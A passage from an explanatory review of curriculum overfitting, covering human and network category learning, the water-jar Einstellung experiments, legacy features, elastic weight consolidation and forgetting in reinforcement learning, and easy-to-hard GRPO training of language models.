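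For each participant, the team also trained a small network with 32 hidden units on the same sequence of bugs. They then identified which of ten strategies best matched each learner's answers. The table gives the share of learners who, at the final test, followed the full solution (the rule plus its exceptions) and the share who followed the rule alone.

| Order of training | People, full solution | People, rule only | Networks, full solution | Networks, rule only |
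|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| No curriculum | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

Both people and networks were biased towards the simple rule. In the first block without a curriculum, people got only 44 per cent of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, because many were applying the rule. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell below chance.

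The bottom row may overstate how much a bad order blocks learning. The complex-to-simple order ends with a block that has no exceptions, so part of the effect may only reflect what the learners saw last. When Rubruck's team gave every network one more block with the standard mix, the harm from this order disappeared, and the benefit of the simple-to-complex order shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on exceptions. The team did not run this control on people.

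### What earlier practice did

A second experiment is closer to curriculum overfitting, because it changed what learners had practised beforehand. Another 1,027 people began with a 270-trial warm-up on bugs of a different colour. Some could answer from a single feature, while others had to combine two. For example, round wings were good with a heart pattern but bad with stripes. Everyone then learned the rule with two exceptions, with or without the simple-to-complex curriculum.

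In the matching networks, the warm-up had a large effect on the hidden layer. Rubruck's team measured this with the participation ratio, a relative of feature rank:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ measures how much the hidden responses vary along one independent direction. If they vary along only one direction, the ratio is 1, and if they vary equally along two, it is 2. After the one-feature warm-up the ratio was 1.09, so the hidden responses to all eight bugs lay almost on a line. After the two-feature warm-up it was 2.93.

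The next table gives the share of people who had reached the full solution by the last block of training.

| Warm-up | No curriculum | Simple to complex |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 41.7% | 78.8% |
| Two features | 51.4% | 73.4% |

People who had practised the simpler rule were less likely than the others to find the exceptions without a curriculum, but did at least as well with one. Networks behaved similarly, though the effects were small. The curriculum raised their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature warm-up and by 1.8 points after the other warm-up.

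To check that the hidden layer was responsible, the team froze it at its random starting values and trained only the output layer. The curriculum still helped, but the type of warm-up no longer mattered (11.1 points against 11.3). This suggests that compressed features were the cause, although the frozen networks also needed much larger starting weights.

A simple start can therefore help or harm, depending on what follows it. The successful curriculum began with a block of only rule trials, and in the second block 87.5 per cent of people in that group were still following the rule alone. By the fifth block, 70.8 per cent had the full solution. One likely reason is that half the trials in the last block were exceptions, so the rule alone was right only half the time. Without a curriculum, people who stopped at the rule could still be right three times out of four.

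The experiment doesn't establish curriculum overfitting. Every group did a warm-up, so there was no from-scratch baseline, and every warm-up was the same length.

The bug experiment also used supervised learning, which makes recovery easier. The experimenters chose which bugs people saw, and because there were only two possible answers, being told "wrong" revealed the right one. A reinforcement learning agent has neither advantage, so raising the share of hard cases may do little once its policy stops exploring.

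### Luchins's water jars

Psychologists studied this kind of trap long before neural networks. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a given amount of water with three jars. For example, with jars A, B and C holding 21, 127 and 3 units, one can get 100 by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). The same method works with jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, but adding A and C is much simpler.

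Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) describes the standard design. People solved six problems that needed a long method, then two that could be solved by either that method or a shorter one. The next problem needed the short method, and the last two allowed either. In one group of college freshmen, 77 per cent of the answers to the first two either-method problems used the long method, as did 62 per cent of the answers to the last two. Luchins called this effect Einstellung, a German word for attitude or set. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* lists it with "negative transfer" among several related terms for interference from prior knowledge.

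Luchins claimed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to practise on between 0 and 40 problems that needed the long method. The table gives the percentage of each group who succeeded on the problems that followed.

| Practice problems | Solved the problem that needed the short method | Used the short method on both of the first two either-way problems | Used the short method on both of the last two |
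|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 76 | 95 |
| 1 | 89 | 22 | 89 |
| 5 | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 | 75 | 12 | 38 |
| 40 | 43 | 7 | 29 |

The first column of results is the most important because it covers problems where the long method gives the wrong answer. Shulman pointed out that people who stick with the long method on a problem that either method solves lose almost nothing, because it takes only seconds once they know it. On the first-column problems, up to ten practice problems did no clear harm, but after 40, fewer than half the group found a solution that nearly everyone without practice had found.

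The result passes both the baseline test and the length test, which few experiments on artificial agents do. The groups averaged only 13 or 14 people, so individual rows are noisy. Tiredness may have contributed, since the longest practice added as much as half an hour to the session, although people kept getting faster at the practice problems.

The water jar experiments are a good precedent for an early task blocking a later one, but it is less clear that they involve the same mechanism. Crooks and McNeil note that people relied less on the practised method when Luchins warned them, "don't be blind". A network can't recover a discarded feature that easily, so these people could probably still find the short method but had stopped looking for it. Eye-tracking research described in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* fits the compression explanation a little better, since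 it suggests that people who never switch methods keep attending to the parts of the problem that the old method uses.

Shulman also ran an animal version that looks a lot like reinforcement learning. Ten hungry rats first learned to take a short path to food. He then used a harness to force each rat along a zig-zag path about fifty times. After he removed the harness, the rats took the zig-zag path far more often than they had before the forced practice. They had already learned the short path, so the practice must have suppressed it.

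### Features that are almost right

In reinforcement learning, the training data change even when the task stays the same, because the policy that collects them keeps improving. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) investigated whether early data have a lasting effect on a network. They started with image classification, where they could control the data exactly.

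Their network trained for 2,500 passes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. During the first 1,000 passes, the team altered the training data in one of three ways and gradually undid the change. The other 1,500 passes used the full, correct data. The network misclassified 14.8 per cent of new images when the data was never altered, 16.8 per cent when the early labels were partly random and changed on every pass, and 19.2 per cent when wrong labels stayed fixed until the team corrected them.

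Starting the network on a small part of the collection and adding images over time did the most harm, though it sounds like the most innocent of the alterations. The network misclassified 23.4 per cent of new images, even though every label it saw was correct. Errors on the training images stayed at about 0.2 per cent in all cases, so the training score alone would not have revealed the problem.

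Igl's team proposed that networks reuse old features that are good enough, which they called legacy features, instead of learning better ones. If so, useless early features should do little harm, because the network would not reuse them. To test this, they trained networks on altered data for 700 passes and then on the full data for 800 more. Between the two stages, they measured how useful the early features were by freezing them and training only a new output layer on the full data.

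Early features that supported about 30 per cent accuracy barely affected the final result, but features that supported about 60 per cent lowered it markedly. The team took this as evidence against dead units as the main cause, since networks still learned well after nearly useless early training.

This could help explain why learning to sweep a puck into a hole kept the robot in Ahn's experiments from learning to push one past a wall. The network might have reused its sweeping features because they were similar to the ones it needed, and been misled where they differed. But the parallel is loose, because Igl's networks learned their training data almost perfectly and did worse only on new images, while Ahn's robot never learned the second task.

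The two accounts of harmful features also differ on what a damaged network looks like. Rubruck's struggling networks used too few directions in the hidden layer, while Igl's used more than healthy networks did, presumably because it takes many mediocre features to replace a few good ones. So here too, a high feature rank can be a misleading sign of a healthy network.

In another test, Igl's team trained a fresh network to copy the damaged network's predictions on the training images, without the true labels. The new network did as well on new images as a network trained normally. The damaged network's predictions on the training images were therefore fine, and the problem was in its features.

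They then applied the same idea to agents trained with PPO. At intervals, they trained a fresh network to copy the agent's policy and value estimates, then replaced the agent's network with it. This improved results in a game where the agent must cross up to four connected rooms, especially on layouts with more rooms. It also raised the average score on unseen levels across six ProcGen benchmark games. In Climber, scores rose on new levels but not on the training levels, as one would expect if the old features generalised badly. The evidence is still indirect, because a fresh network would also restore lost plasticity, and the team checked for dead units only in the image networks.

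### Simple policies that give way suddenly

An early, simple solution doesn't always last. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents to control a mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. In a typical run, the agents went through three phases:

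1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if that is on the way.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

Performance stayed almost flat within each phase and then improved abruptly. The policy did not drift smoothly from one behaviour to the next.

Elliott's team also estimated each policy's complexity with a measure called the local learning coefficient, λ, which is low when many nearby settings of the weights perform about equally well. Across 25 agents, λ averaged about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

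Their theory explains why a simple policy can hold out against a better one. For an idealised learner that weighs up all possible policies after n episodes, the preferred policy is the one with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × log n

where regret is the average reward that the policy misses. Suppose the better policy has a complexity 100 higher and earns 0.1 more reward per episode. The learner switches to it after about 9,100 episodes. If the advantage is only 0.01, the switch takes about 117,000. Elliott and colleagues have not proved that ordinary gradient-based training follows this formula, but the plateaus and the rising complexity are what it predicts.

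The advantage of looking for the cheese outside the corner depends on the training mix and on how much reward the mouse loses by taking a detour. A ten-step detour reduces the reward by about a quarter at a discount of 0.97 per step, and by about a tenth at 0.99. Agents stayed in the first phase longer when detours lost them less reward. When the cheese is always in the corner, looking elsewhere has no advantage. Earlier work on a similar environment found that agents trained this way keep going to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

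This suggests a risk for curricula that train on only the easiest cases until the agent masters them. Including even a few harder cases gives the better policy an advantage, so the agent can eventually learn it. But these experiments kept the mix of cases fixed throughout each run, so they don't show how hard it is to leave the corner policy after a long stage with cheese only in the corner.

The weights also kept changing after the agents had mastered the task. In every run, estimated complexity fell gradually during the third phase while the policy stayed nearly the same, so continued practice was simplifying how the agents produced that behaviour. This simplification may be harmless, or it may remove features a later task would need. Elliott's team did not train these agents on a second task, so they did not test which is true.

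## How it differs from catastrophic forgetting

In curriculum overfitting, habits from earlier training persist and interfere with a later task, whereas in catastrophic forgetting the agent loses old skills as it trains on a new task. The two can look alike, because an agent that has lost a skill the later task requires will also learn that task slowly.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, separate two kinds of harm in image classifiers that learn one task after another. Forward harm is negative transfer, measured as extra error on the later task. Backward harm is measured on the earlier task:

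backward harm = (error on the earlier task after the later training) − (error on it before)

Curriculum overfitting is one way that training on earlier tasks can impair learning on later ones, whereas catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. An agent can have both problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. On the Hard sequence of robot tasks, Ahn and colleagues found that copying the behaviour of old policies cut SAC's average loss of success on old tasks from 0.504 to 0.005, but SAC did as badly on new tasks as before.

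### The stability-plasticity trade-off

Stability, the ability to keep old skills, conflicts with plasticity because a neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. Limiting changes to those weights protects old skills but slows new learning.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure both on a single learning curve. Their agents first learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and then go on training by acting in the same task. For this second phase,

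stability = (lowest return) − (starting return)

plasticity = (highest return) − (lowest return)

The starting level is the starting policy's return or the average return of the recorded experience, whichever is higher. The highest return the agent reaches equals this level plus stability plus plasticity. An agent that starts at 60, falls to 20 and climbs to 90 has a stability of −40 and a plasticity of 70, and 60 − 40 + 70 = 90. An agent that stays at 60 throughout scores zero on both.

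A fall in performance followed by a recovery raises the plasticity score, so a high score doesn't always mean the agent improved. An agent that drops from 60 to 0 and returns to 60 has a plasticity of 60 but no net improvement. Net improvement is the sum of the two scores. Neither score measures how readily a network can change its outputs, which is what "plasticity" meant in the experiments on dormant units and feature rank.

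### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known way to buy stability is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After the network learns task A, it trains on task B with a penalty for moving each weight:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, an estimate of how much the network's outputs on task A would change if weight i moved. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more for task A.

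Kirkpatrick's team compared elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with a penalty that resisted changes to all weights equally, using images of handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. The equal penalty preserved part of task A but kept the network from learning task B properly, while EWC allowed it to learn both. On sets of ten Atari games, with each game's score capped at 1, agents without EWC never got a total above 1, while agents with EWC learned several games.

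The method relies on there being a good solution to task B close to the solution for task A. Large networks make this likely, since many settings of their weights work equally well, but it can fail if the two tasks call for opposite behaviour in similar situations. Take a single weight whose best value for task B alone is some distance from its old value, and let h be the curvature of task B's error. The weight ends up moving only a fraction

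h / (h + λF)

of the way. If λF is a tenth of h, it moves 91 per cent of the way, and if λF is nine times h, it moves 10 per cent. F records how useful the weight was for task A and takes no account of the harm it does to task B. If one weight makes a robot arm sweep wherever the puck is, F will be large, so EWC holds in place the weight that most needs to change.

Longer training on the first task may make this worse. F grows with the inverse square of a robot policy's exploration noise, much as the sharpness of PPO's objective does, so a tenfold drop in noise makes the penalty about a hundred times stronger for the same λ. With a softmax policy, F instead shrinks as the policy becomes more deterministic. These predictions come only from arithmetic, and testing them would take runs with first stages of different lengths.

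In the experiments of Ahn and colleagues, EWC made negative transfer worse than plain fine-tuning did in three of six comparisons and slightly milder in the other three. For PPO, EWC did the most harm on the Easy sequence, where the average change in success rate went from −0.379 to −0.536. So protecting old weights, as EWC does, doesn't cure curriculum overfitting and sometimes makes it worse.

### Poor transfer that was really forgetting

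Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, examined agents that seemed to gain nothing from pre-training. Their main test was NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon that changes with each playthrough. The pre-trained agent had learned to imitate a strong hand-written bot from 115 billion recorded moves, and it scored over 5,000 points. The team then trained it further with a version of PPO. Each score below is the average of 1,000 games from the end of a training run.

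| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 |
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 647 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuned with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuned with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Behavioural cloning penalises the agent for departing from the bot's moves in recorded games, while kickstarting penalises it for departing from the pre-trained policy in whatever situations it now meets.

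Plain fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch, which would count as negative transfer on the baseline test alone. But with kickstarting, which holds the agent to its old skills, the score was sixteen times higher. If those skills had been in the way, kickstarting should have lowered the score further.

Wołczyk's team attribute the loss to the order in which the agent meets parts of the game. Because its imitation of the bot was imperfect, the pre-trained agent rarely left the first dungeon level. Its early fine-tuning data therefore came almost entirely from that level, and the updates changed weights that also held its skills for deeper levels. The agent had lost those skills by the time it could get further down. The team also switched off the entropy bonus whenever they used a protective method, so some of the gain may come from that change.

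The same thing happened to a robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg, and push an object around a wall, in that order. The team first trained the arm on the last two jobs until it always succeeded. When they fine-tuned it on the whole sequence, it learned no faster than an arm trained from scratch. After 100,000 steps its success at pushing around the wall had fallen to zero, although it still gave high probability to some of the right actions. It later relearned the job with a different policy. With behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four jobs 80 per cent of the time.

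In this sequence, the arm lost its wall-pushing skill while it practised other things, whereas the arm that Ahn's team trained on sweeping could not learn a wall-pushing task. Forgetting grows with the time an agent spends away from a skill after the switch, while curriculum overfitting grows with the time spent on the earlier task before the switch. Wołczyk's team found that forgetting got worse when more of the new task came before the part the agent already knew.

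In a toy problem from the same work, one weight can cause both failures. An agent on a line must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. Its only input is −c on the way out and c on the way back. It steps right with probability σ(w × input + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The team first trained it only on the way home, where it should always go left.

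The agent can learn this through b or through w. If b = −3 and w = 0, it steps right only 5 per cent of the time on both legs. Its old habit then keeps it from reaching the apple, and every update that makes it step right more often on the way out also makes it forget how to get home. If instead wc = −3 and b = 0, it steps right 5 per cent of the time on the way back and 95 per cent of the time on the way out, so the two legs don't conflict. Small values of c encourage the agent to rely on b, and in the experiments they led to more forgetting and less success.

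### When protection does harm

Protecting an old policy can also block learning. Kickstarting, the best method in NetHack, failed completely on the robot sequence and on Montezuma's Revenge. It held the agent to its old outputs even on the first two robot jobs and in the early rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, which pre-training had not covered. With EWC, the agent learned faster on Montezuma's Revenge but levelled off at a lower return than with plain fine-tuning. Wołczyk's team warn that such methods can do harm if the old policy is poor.

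Li and colleagues tested how much the quality of the pre-trained policy matters. They combined 21 pairs of task and dataset with three pre-training methods, which made 63 settings, and ran each ten times. They compared methods that protect the pre-trained policy with methods that keep training on the recorded data. When the policy was clearly better than the data, protecting it worked better in 24 of 32 settings. When the policy was clearly worse, relying on the data worked better in 19 of 23. In 13 of those 23, resetting all the weights and keeping only the data did better than keeping both.

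Strong protection had a downside even for good policies. Collecting 5,000 steps of new experience before updating the agent's weights, a light form of protection, beat a penalty on unfamiliar actions in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty won mainly when the policy was already close to the best possible. These agents stayed on one task throughout, so the results show how to treat a good or bad starting policy but don't show how switching stages affects it.

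### Two stages that overwrite each other

Some curricula fail in either order. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, built a small example and called the failure "policy overwriting". An agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1:

1. It sees a signal H, which is 1 in one episode out of ten. It earns 0.5 if its first choice differs from H.
2. It sees a signal Z, which a coin flip sets to 0 or 1. It earns 1 if Z is 1 and its second choice equals H, but it can no longer see H.

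Since H is usually 0, the best plan is to choose the opposite of H and then choose 0. This earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average.

The curriculum has two practice stages, and each changes one thing. In stage one, H is 1 in nine out of ten episodes. In stage two, Z is 1 exactly when the first choice was 0, instead of being a coin flip. The table shows how an agent behaves after mastering each stage and how much reward that behavior earns on the real task.

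| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Reward on the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | Opposite of H | 0 | 0.95 |
| After stage one | Opposite of H | 1 | 0.55 |
| After stage two | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Stage one teaches the right first choice and the wrong second one, while stage two teaches the right second choice but also teaches the agent to always start with 0, because that makes the larger reward available. An agent that finishes on stage one earns 0.55, and one that finishes on stage two earns 0.50, the same as guessing. Alternating between the stages only moves the agent back and forth between these two behaviors.

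Forgetting is part of the problem, since each stage erases the correct rule learned in the other. But protecting the whole policy learned in stage one would preserve its wrong second choice along with its right first choice. Training a fresh agent on the real task would avoid the problem, as would a curriculum in which every rule that is correct in one stage stays correct in later stages. In a puzzle about pushing a box to a goal, for example, the designer can start with the box next to the goal and move it farther away at each stage, so that the final push stays the same.

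Some curriculum stages teach a wrong rule from the start. In one version of the box puzzle, pushing a yellow box into the goal earns 10 points and pushing a blue one loses 10, and three boxes in four are blue. If a practice stage makes every box yellow without changing which ones lose points, a push earns −5 on average, so the agent learns never to push. When four automatic curriculum generators could change the colour, they produced agents that failed the real puzzle. When they couldn't, all four produced agents that solved it, and those agents learned faster than with direct training. This is negative transfer but not curriculum overfitting, because the rule was wrong however briefly the agent practised it.

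### Old tasks improve while new ones stall

The clearest case that forgetting can't explain comes from Banyan, a simulated world that Seth and colleagues built to control how varied an agent's training is. The agent moves around a six-by-six grid, picks up objects and combines them to make a goal object. It can see the goal but not the recipe. Each task pairs a wall layout with a recipe. Recipes are one to six levels deep, so each set of tasks contains an easy-to-hard curriculum.

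When the tasks changed only once, agents trained on more layouts, more kinds of object or more recipe structures started the new set of tasks closer to the success rate they had reached on the old one. In a similar test, where a moving point pushes objects together, the drop in success at the switch shrank from about 0.95 after training on one set of objects to about 0.5 after training on 1,000.

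The team then ran PPO through ten sets of tasks in a row, with 100 million steps on each and no resets. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of a set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 0.79 on the third set to 0.81 on the tenth. Yet the agents trained on the most varied sets kept improving on the first set without practising it, from about 0.77 when they left it to 0.93 after all ten sets.

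Forgetting would produce the opposite pattern, with old tasks getting worse as the agent masters new ones. The team also tried remedies for forgetting, but neither replay, which returned agents to an earlier set of tasks for an extra 20 per cent of training, nor a separate output layer for each set removed the plateau. With separate layers, success dropped to about 0.1 at each switch, and the agents lost the improvement on old tasks.

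Loss of plasticity isn't an obvious explanation either. Continual backpropagation, which replaces little-used units, did not restore improvement, and neither did larger networks or a transformer. Seth's team suggest that later updates refine what all the tasks have in common, which limits learning of what is specific to the new ones. They suspect a form of primacy bias, in which features from the first sets shape everything learned afterwards, but they have not tested this.

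The plateau does not meet the definition of curriculum overfitting. The study has no from-scratch baseline for the later sets, but the first set gives a rough one, because the network started fresh and trained for the same 100 million steps. Agents with the most varied training did slightly better on the tenth set (0.81) than on the first (0.77). Their earlier training seems to have helped a little, though much less than it helped agents with moderately varied training. The team varied the diversity of each stage but not its length, so the length test remains open.

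The trade-off between stability and plasticity is clearest in Kinetix, a physics game the team used as a check. Agents with moderately varied training kept improving on new sets but forgot the first one, while agents with the most varied training improved on the first set but stalled on new ones.

### Telling the failures apart

Four measurements together can distinguish curriculum overfitting from catastrophic forgetting. The first is the agent's score on the old task, measured at intervals after the switch to the new task, with the weights frozen during each test. A drop in this score alone doesn't rule out curriculum overfitting, because an agent that keeps training without protection against forgetting often loses old skills even when its old habits also blocked the new task.

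The second is the comparison with a fresh agent, and the third is a full weight reset at the switch. With an empty replay buffer, a full reset makes the agent a fresh one, so it can only return performance to the from-scratch level. This helps if earlier training did harm, but it erases useful skills if the agent only needed to keep them. For forgetting, it is more useful to compare against an agent whose old skills were protected.

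The fourth is an exploration reset, which returns the randomness of the agent's actions to its starting level and leaves the other weights unchanged. It helped the reaching arm with the locked joint adapt.

The table lists the expected result of each measurement. "Untested" marks a prediction of the proposed mechanism that no experiment described so far has checked. "Calculated" marks a result from a worked example.

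| Failure | Old-task score after the switch | Compared with a fresh agent | Full weight reset | Exploration reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a skill the later task needs | Falls early | Level or worse | Only matches a fresh agent; protecting the skill does far better | Untested: no help, and may speed up the loss |
| Overfitting through lost plasticity | Untested: may stay or fall | Worse | Restores learning | Untested: little help |
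| Overfitting through a policy that no longer explores | Calculated: stays high for a long time | Calculated: worse | Untested on its own: restores learning | Speeds up learning |
| Overfitting through discarded features | Untested: stays high at first | Worse on new images; untested for agents | Untested at a task switch: restores learning | Untested: little help |
| Policy overwriting | Calculated: falls as the next stage takes over | Calculated: worse | Untested: no help between stages, because the last stage still teaches a wrong rule | Untested: no help until the agent trains on the real task |
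| Plateau after very varied training | Rises | Roughly level, by an indirect comparison | Untested: no clear prediction | Untested: no clear prediction |

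## Easy-to-hard reinforcement learning in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at maths, planning and programming, and some order the problems from easy to hard. Unlike the robot arms, these models start with a great deal of knowledge. A network with random weights couldn't even write a sentence, so the fair baseline is the same pre-trained model trained directly on the hard problems.

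### Checkable answers and the GRPO update

The usual method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning and an answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the whole response is one episode. Because the reward comes only at the end, rewards on hard problems are sparse, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

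Most of the experiments in this area use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no critic. The model writes a group of N answers to the same question, and the group's average reward takes the place of the critic's estimate. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, set out a simplified version of the update. Each answer i gets an advantage

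A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r_i is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then minimises

loss = −(1/N) Σ A_i log π(y_i | q)

where π(y_i | q) is the probability that the model writes answer y_i to question q. An answer that beat the group's average becomes more likely, and one that fell short becomes less likely. The full version adds clipping, as in PPO, and a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

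The table works this out for groups of eight answers.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Average size of the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

### Why a mastered problem teaches nothing

If all eight answers are right, each one's reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. The same happens if all eight are wrong.

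The average size of the advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. The signal is strongest when the model succeeds half the time, and it fades as the success rate nears 100 per cent, as it did for the two-action softmax policy. If the model solves a problem 95 per cent of the time, about two in three groups of eight are entirely right and contribute nothing. At 99 per cent, 92 per cent of groups contribute nothing. The same share contributes nothing at 1 per cent, because those groups are entirely wrong.

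Kim's team call a problem saturated when the model solves it on nearly every try. They had a model with 1.5 billion parameters make 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. Ordinary training with a variant of GRPO on those 2,147 problems raised its average score on five maths tests from 40.6 to 40.7 per cent.

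The model could still learn from its rare failures on these saturated problems. The team took one wrong answer to each problem, cut it off at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. Its score rose to 44.5 per cent, slightly above the 44.0 per cent it reached after training on the same number of new problems of medium difficulty. When it started from the question instead, the model hardly ever reached the points where it went wrong.

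A curriculum stage that runs until the model has mastered it therefore teaches the model almost nothing in its last steps. But a zero advantage also means no further updates to the weights, so practice on a mastered task shouldn't keep hardening the policy the way it did for the two-action agent. That fits the near-zero change from training on saturated problems. Kim and colleagues didn't then train the model on harder problems, though, so their result doesn't show whether mastering an easy stage hinders learning a later one. The model might also pick up bad habits before it masters the easy stage.

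### A curriculum that helps on one task and hurts on another

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested several training orders. In the Blocksworld task, the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another, and the four training levels need plans of one, two, four and six moves. In Countdown, it must combine two, three, four or five numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The team also trained on the first four difficulty levels of MATH.

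Every run used GRPO for 1,600 steps, or 12,800 samples, with eight answers per question. The balanced schedule picked all four levels with equal probability throughout. The staged schedule trained on one level at a time, from easiest to hardest. A third schedule used a sliding window, which numbers the levels k = 0 to 3 and gives each one a weight of

exp(−(x − k)² / 2s²), with x = 3(t/T)^β

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and s sets the width of the window. A small β moves the window off the easy levels quickly. By this formula, its centre reaches the second level after about 20 steps with β = 0.25, 180 steps with β = 0.5, and 370 steps with β = 0.75.

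The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at the hardest training level (six-move plans or five numbers). The models are Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

| Schedule | Qwen 1.5B, Blocksworld | Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | Llama 3B, Blocksworld | Llama 3B, Countdown | Qwen 3B, Blocksworld | Qwen 3B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
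| Hard problems only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 72.4 | 27.7 |
| Balanced | 26.3 | 18.1 | 38.9 | 47.9 | 38.8 | 23.6 |
| Staged | 5.8 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 42.1 | 38.7 |
| Window, β = 0.25 | 32.9 | 18.9 | 44.1 | 46.5 | 53.3 | 43.5 |
| Window, β = 0.5 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 27.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 |
| Window, β = 0.75 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 21.1 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 16.7 |

With the smallest model, staged training did much worse than balanced training on Blocksworld (5.8 per cent against 26.3) but much better on Countdown (31.5 against 18.1). With Llama, staged training did much worse on both tasks. On MATH, staging made almost no difference to the smallest model, which scored 46.7 per cent with stages and 46.3 without.

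Some of these figures are uncertain because Parashar's team report different values elsewhere. They give 21.1 instead of 26.3 for the smallest model's balanced run on Blocksworld, and 41.7 instead of 23.6 for the larger Qwen's balanced run on Countdown. With the higher Countdown figure, staged training would do slightly worse than balanced training instead of better. The results are averages over three seeds.

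### Was it the order or the amount of practice?

A cosine schedule provides a cleaner comparison because it differs from the balanced schedule only in order. It shifts smoothly from favouring the easiest level to favouring the hardest, and over the whole run it uses 3,200 samples from each level, the same number as the balanced schedule. The smallest model finished with 0.0 per cent on six-move plans. On four-move plans it reached 15.5 per cent, against 84.5 per cent with balanced training. The larger Qwen model scored 52.0 per cent on six-move plans with the cosine schedule and 38.8 per cent without it, so an easy start isn't always harmful.

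Parashar and colleagues blame overfitting to the easiest problems, which they say can teach a model to prefer short answers and shortcuts. Llama's staged run on Blocksworld fits this explanation. It ended with 100 per cent on one-move plans and zero on every longer plan, including the two-move plans it practised next. Balanced training brought the same model to 100 per cent on both one-move and two-move plans. A model that has learned to answer with a single move will get every two-move problem wrong, and a group of answers that are all wrong provides no reward signal to change it. But the team didn't publish an analysis of Llama's wrong answers.

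The three window settings come close to testing how time spent on easy levels affects the score. In five of the six columns, the score fell each time the window stayed longer on the easy levels. The exception is the smallest model on Countdown, which did best with the middle setting. However, the team also narrowed the window as they slowed it down, and a slower window leaves less time for hard problems. Less time on hard problems can't fully explain the lower scores, since the smallest model saw more hard samples with the middle setting than with balanced training (3,580 against 3,200) and still scored lower on Blocksworld (10.5 against 26.3).

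The baseline test is harder to apply. On Blocksworld, two of the three models scored zero when they trained only on hard problems, so no curriculum could do worse. The larger Qwen model scored 72.4 per cent that way and 42.1 per cent with staged training. The gap may reflect negative transfer, but it may also reflect how many hard problems each model saw, because the first model trained on them for all 12,800 samples and the staged model used only part of its budget on them. A fair comparison would give both the same number of hard samples.

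### Six models for which order didn't matter

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent effect of order at all. They trained six models, with between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters, on three kinds of synthetic problem:

- word problems that need a chain of arithmetic steps, with one to five steps in training and six to 18 in the harder tests
- word problems that ask for the total of a list of quantities, with two to ten quantities in training and 11 to 19 in the tests
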